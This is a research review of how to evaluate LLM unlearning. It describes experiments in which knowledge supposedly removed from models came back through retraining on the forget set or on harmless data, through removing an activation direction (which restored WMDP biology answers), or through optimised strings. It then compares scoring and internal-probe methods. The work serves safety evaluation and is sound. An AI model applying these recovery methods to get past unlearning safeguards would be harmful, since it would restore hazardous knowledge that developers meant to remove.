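Some of the recovery may also be new learning. After unlearning with one version of NPO, retraining on the forget set raised accuracy to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and retraining together improved the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained on the same texts again.

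Retraining can also fail because unlearning ruined the model, so failure doesn't prove a clean removal. When Xu and colleagues used larger training steps for gradient ascent, retraining brought accuracy back to only 2.1% on removed material and 1.8% on retained material. They classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it also damages other knowledge. Developers want forgetting that is permanent and leaves other knowledge intact.

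The researchers found one possible case, in a model unlearned with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Its accuracy on removed material fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining on retained material. But they didn't retrain this model on the forget set, which had restored accuracy fastest elsewhere, and its accuracy on retained material was still seven points below the original model's.

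### The same sentence with another name

Harmless training data can bring back an answer that it doesn't contain. To find out which data do this, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten TOFU authors in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, then tested it on questions that asked for the authors' full names. Before the test, they retrained it either on other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. They measured how alike two sentences look as

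similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

The name questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. Training on the name questions also restored more of the removed names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the name questions restored removed names, while training on the other questions restored none.

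This is strong evidence of residual knowledge, because the questions about different authors didn't contain the removed names and a model could hardly guess an exact full name. The other set's failure is surprising, since it did contain Al-Kuwaiti's name and birthplace. Unlearning had probably suppressed the model's tendency to complete "The author's full name is", and training on other names restored it.

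An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that training on data about the removed topic restored the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the models had more training on some than on others. With equal training, most of the difference disappeared. Training on meaningless Latin filler restored Harry Potter answers about as well as training on text about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues measured this by word overlap, so the models may partly have regained the ability to write fluent sentences rather than the facts.

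Their remedy, rewriting the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning, made the removed answers harder to restore and reduced the damage to other abilities.

### Correct letters without correct reasons

Multiple-choice scores can make recovery look more complete than it is. In one test with an optimised string, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when the model only had to pick a letter and 26.3% when they scored the text of its answer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model wrote this text freely or chose among four given texts. A score of 26.3% is about what guessing among four texts would achieve, but it would be a substantial recovery if the model wrote the answers itself.

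In a small study posted on a forum in 2026, a researcher removed one direction from the activations of two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. Their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.0% to 53.9% and from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then read a sample of the models' replies to questions where their answers had changed. Only 40% of one model's replies and 47% of the other's gave reasoning that supported the correct answer. Even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, only 60–63% of replies did so, which means some of the poor reasoning came from the unlearning itself.

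The same researcher also retrained unlearned models on school maths problems, which can't teach biology. A model unlearned with GradDiff rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on the biology questions, but its score on the broad exam MMLU also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the model had probably just regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. A model unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on biology while its MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain its gain in biology.

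### Scoring what a model writes

Word overlap with the correct answer can make a model that gets a fact wrong seem to remember more than one that gets it right. Suppose the correct answer is "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi, Pakistan." A model that replies "Karachi" reproduces one of the seven words, or 14%. A model that replies "Hina Ameen was born in Lahore, Pakistan" names the wrong city but reproduces six, or 86%. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a similar example.

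Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on facts about a group of TOFU authors and 30 on similar data without those facts, then tested how well 12 scoring methods separated the two sets of models. For each method, they report the probability that a model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.79 for word overlap and 0.95 for the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to models that also process images, and finds that even methods based on the same answer probabilities can behave differently.

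Another language model can judge whether a reply has the right meaning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes such judges as often more accurate than the older measures. For example, a judge can recognise that "born in London" and "born in the UK" are consistent (*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). But a judge that accepts "the UK" may also reward a guess, since a name alone can suggest a country. Judges also vary in quality, and Chen and colleagues found that a larger one isn't always better. Even a perfect judge has only the reply to assess, so it can't tell whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out.

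### Looking for the fact inside the model

A model can hold a fact without stating it, so some researchers look for the fact in its activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) start from the original model, which knows the fact. They copy a retain-only model's activations into one of its layers and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they repeat this with the unlearned model's activations. For each layer,

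share erased = fall with the unlearned model ÷ fall with the retain-only model

They limit this share to between 0 and 1, then average it over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the retain-only model caused a larger fall. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations help the original model no more than those of a model that never knew the fact.

This score distinguished models with the knowledge from models without it with a probability of 0.971, compared with 0.722 for word overlap in the same experiment. Centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models represent the same text, reached only 0.648. Xu and colleagues use this measure as part of their evidence that knowledge survives. They compare the unlearned model with the original rather than with a retain-only model, but the 0.648 result is still a reason to be cautious about that evidence.

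Other internal tests can make a fact seem erased when it isn't. The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations directly into words. After a model had been trained to prefer replies like "I don't know", the lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 for the answer "historical fiction", while Lee and colleagues' method gave 0.209 (higher scores indicate more erasure). Unlearning had changed the activations so that the lens could no longer decode them, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

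Lee and colleagues' method needs a retain-only model to give its scores a clear meaning, although it ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order without one as with one. It can't detect over-suppression because its score is capped at 1. Lee and colleagues tested it only on TOFU.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to do without a retain-only model in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They take a question about a subject, replace the identifying name, and calculate

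difference = activations for the question − activations for the version with the name replaced

The researchers expect the differences for many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models they tested, the differences were more scattered for 100 questions about the authors in TOFU than for 96 about Harry Potter. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, and this alone could cause some scatter. A model can also recognise a famous name without knowing a particular fact about it.

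After unlearning, scatter had a correlation of about 0.5 with how much knowledge came back, so it accounted for only a quarter of the variation. The direction of the correlation depended on the recovery method. Less scatter went with more recovery when the prompt contained examples, but with less recovery when the researchers optimised the prompt or altered the activations. A developer therefore couldn't tell from scatter alone whether a model was safe. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing on average, so the correlation for that method is based on differences between very small gains.

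### Why passing a test doesn't prove deletion

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue that a model can pass a fixed set of questions while the information can still be reached another way. They want developers to test the model on the original questions, then on the same questions in other wordings, languages and scripts, and finally by deliberately trying to recover the information, including through retraining. They accept that even this can't certify deletion, because someone may find a route that nobody tested.

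The argument is sound, but their own experiment supports it only weakly. After unlearning TOFU facts in English, a Llama 3 model passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi in Devanagari. The test compares the model's answer probabilities with those of a retain-only model, and a p-value above 0.1 is a pass. A model can fail because it retains the facts, or because it is damaged or suppresses them too strongly. One of their models lost all its measured usefulness after gradient ascent and failed with a p-value of about 10⁻²². The failure in Devanagari therefore doesn't show that anyone could get the facts by asking in Hindi. Skow and colleagues' comparison of the two scripts is better evidence, because they measured the probability of the correct answer directly.

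### Which control rules out what

No single control covers every explanation, and most of them leave some doubt.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A retain-only model fails the same questions | Guessing, or deduction from retained facts | Chance differences between training runs |
| A model trained without the supporting facts still answers | Deduction from those facts | Guessing, or deduction from other facts |
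| The score is well above the best guessing strategy | Lucky guesses | Deduction |
| The original model could answer the question in the same form | A weakness that existed before unlearning | Damage caused by unlearning |
| The facts are invented | Knowledge from the model's earlier training | Guesses based on names and other clues |
| The prompt has no clues, and search and memory are off | Knowledge from outside the model | Deduction inside the model |
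| A retain-only model gains much less from the same retraining | New learning during the test | A return of general ability |
| Scores on unrelated subjects stay the same | General damage or general recovery | Damage limited to related subjects |
| The model fails in many wordings, languages and formats | A block on one form of question | Forms that nobody tested |
| The model writes and correctly explains its answer | A lucky choice of letter | Whether it remembered or deduced the answer |
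| Activation patching shows as much erasure as in a retain-only model | A fact that the model holds but doesn't state | Over-suppression |
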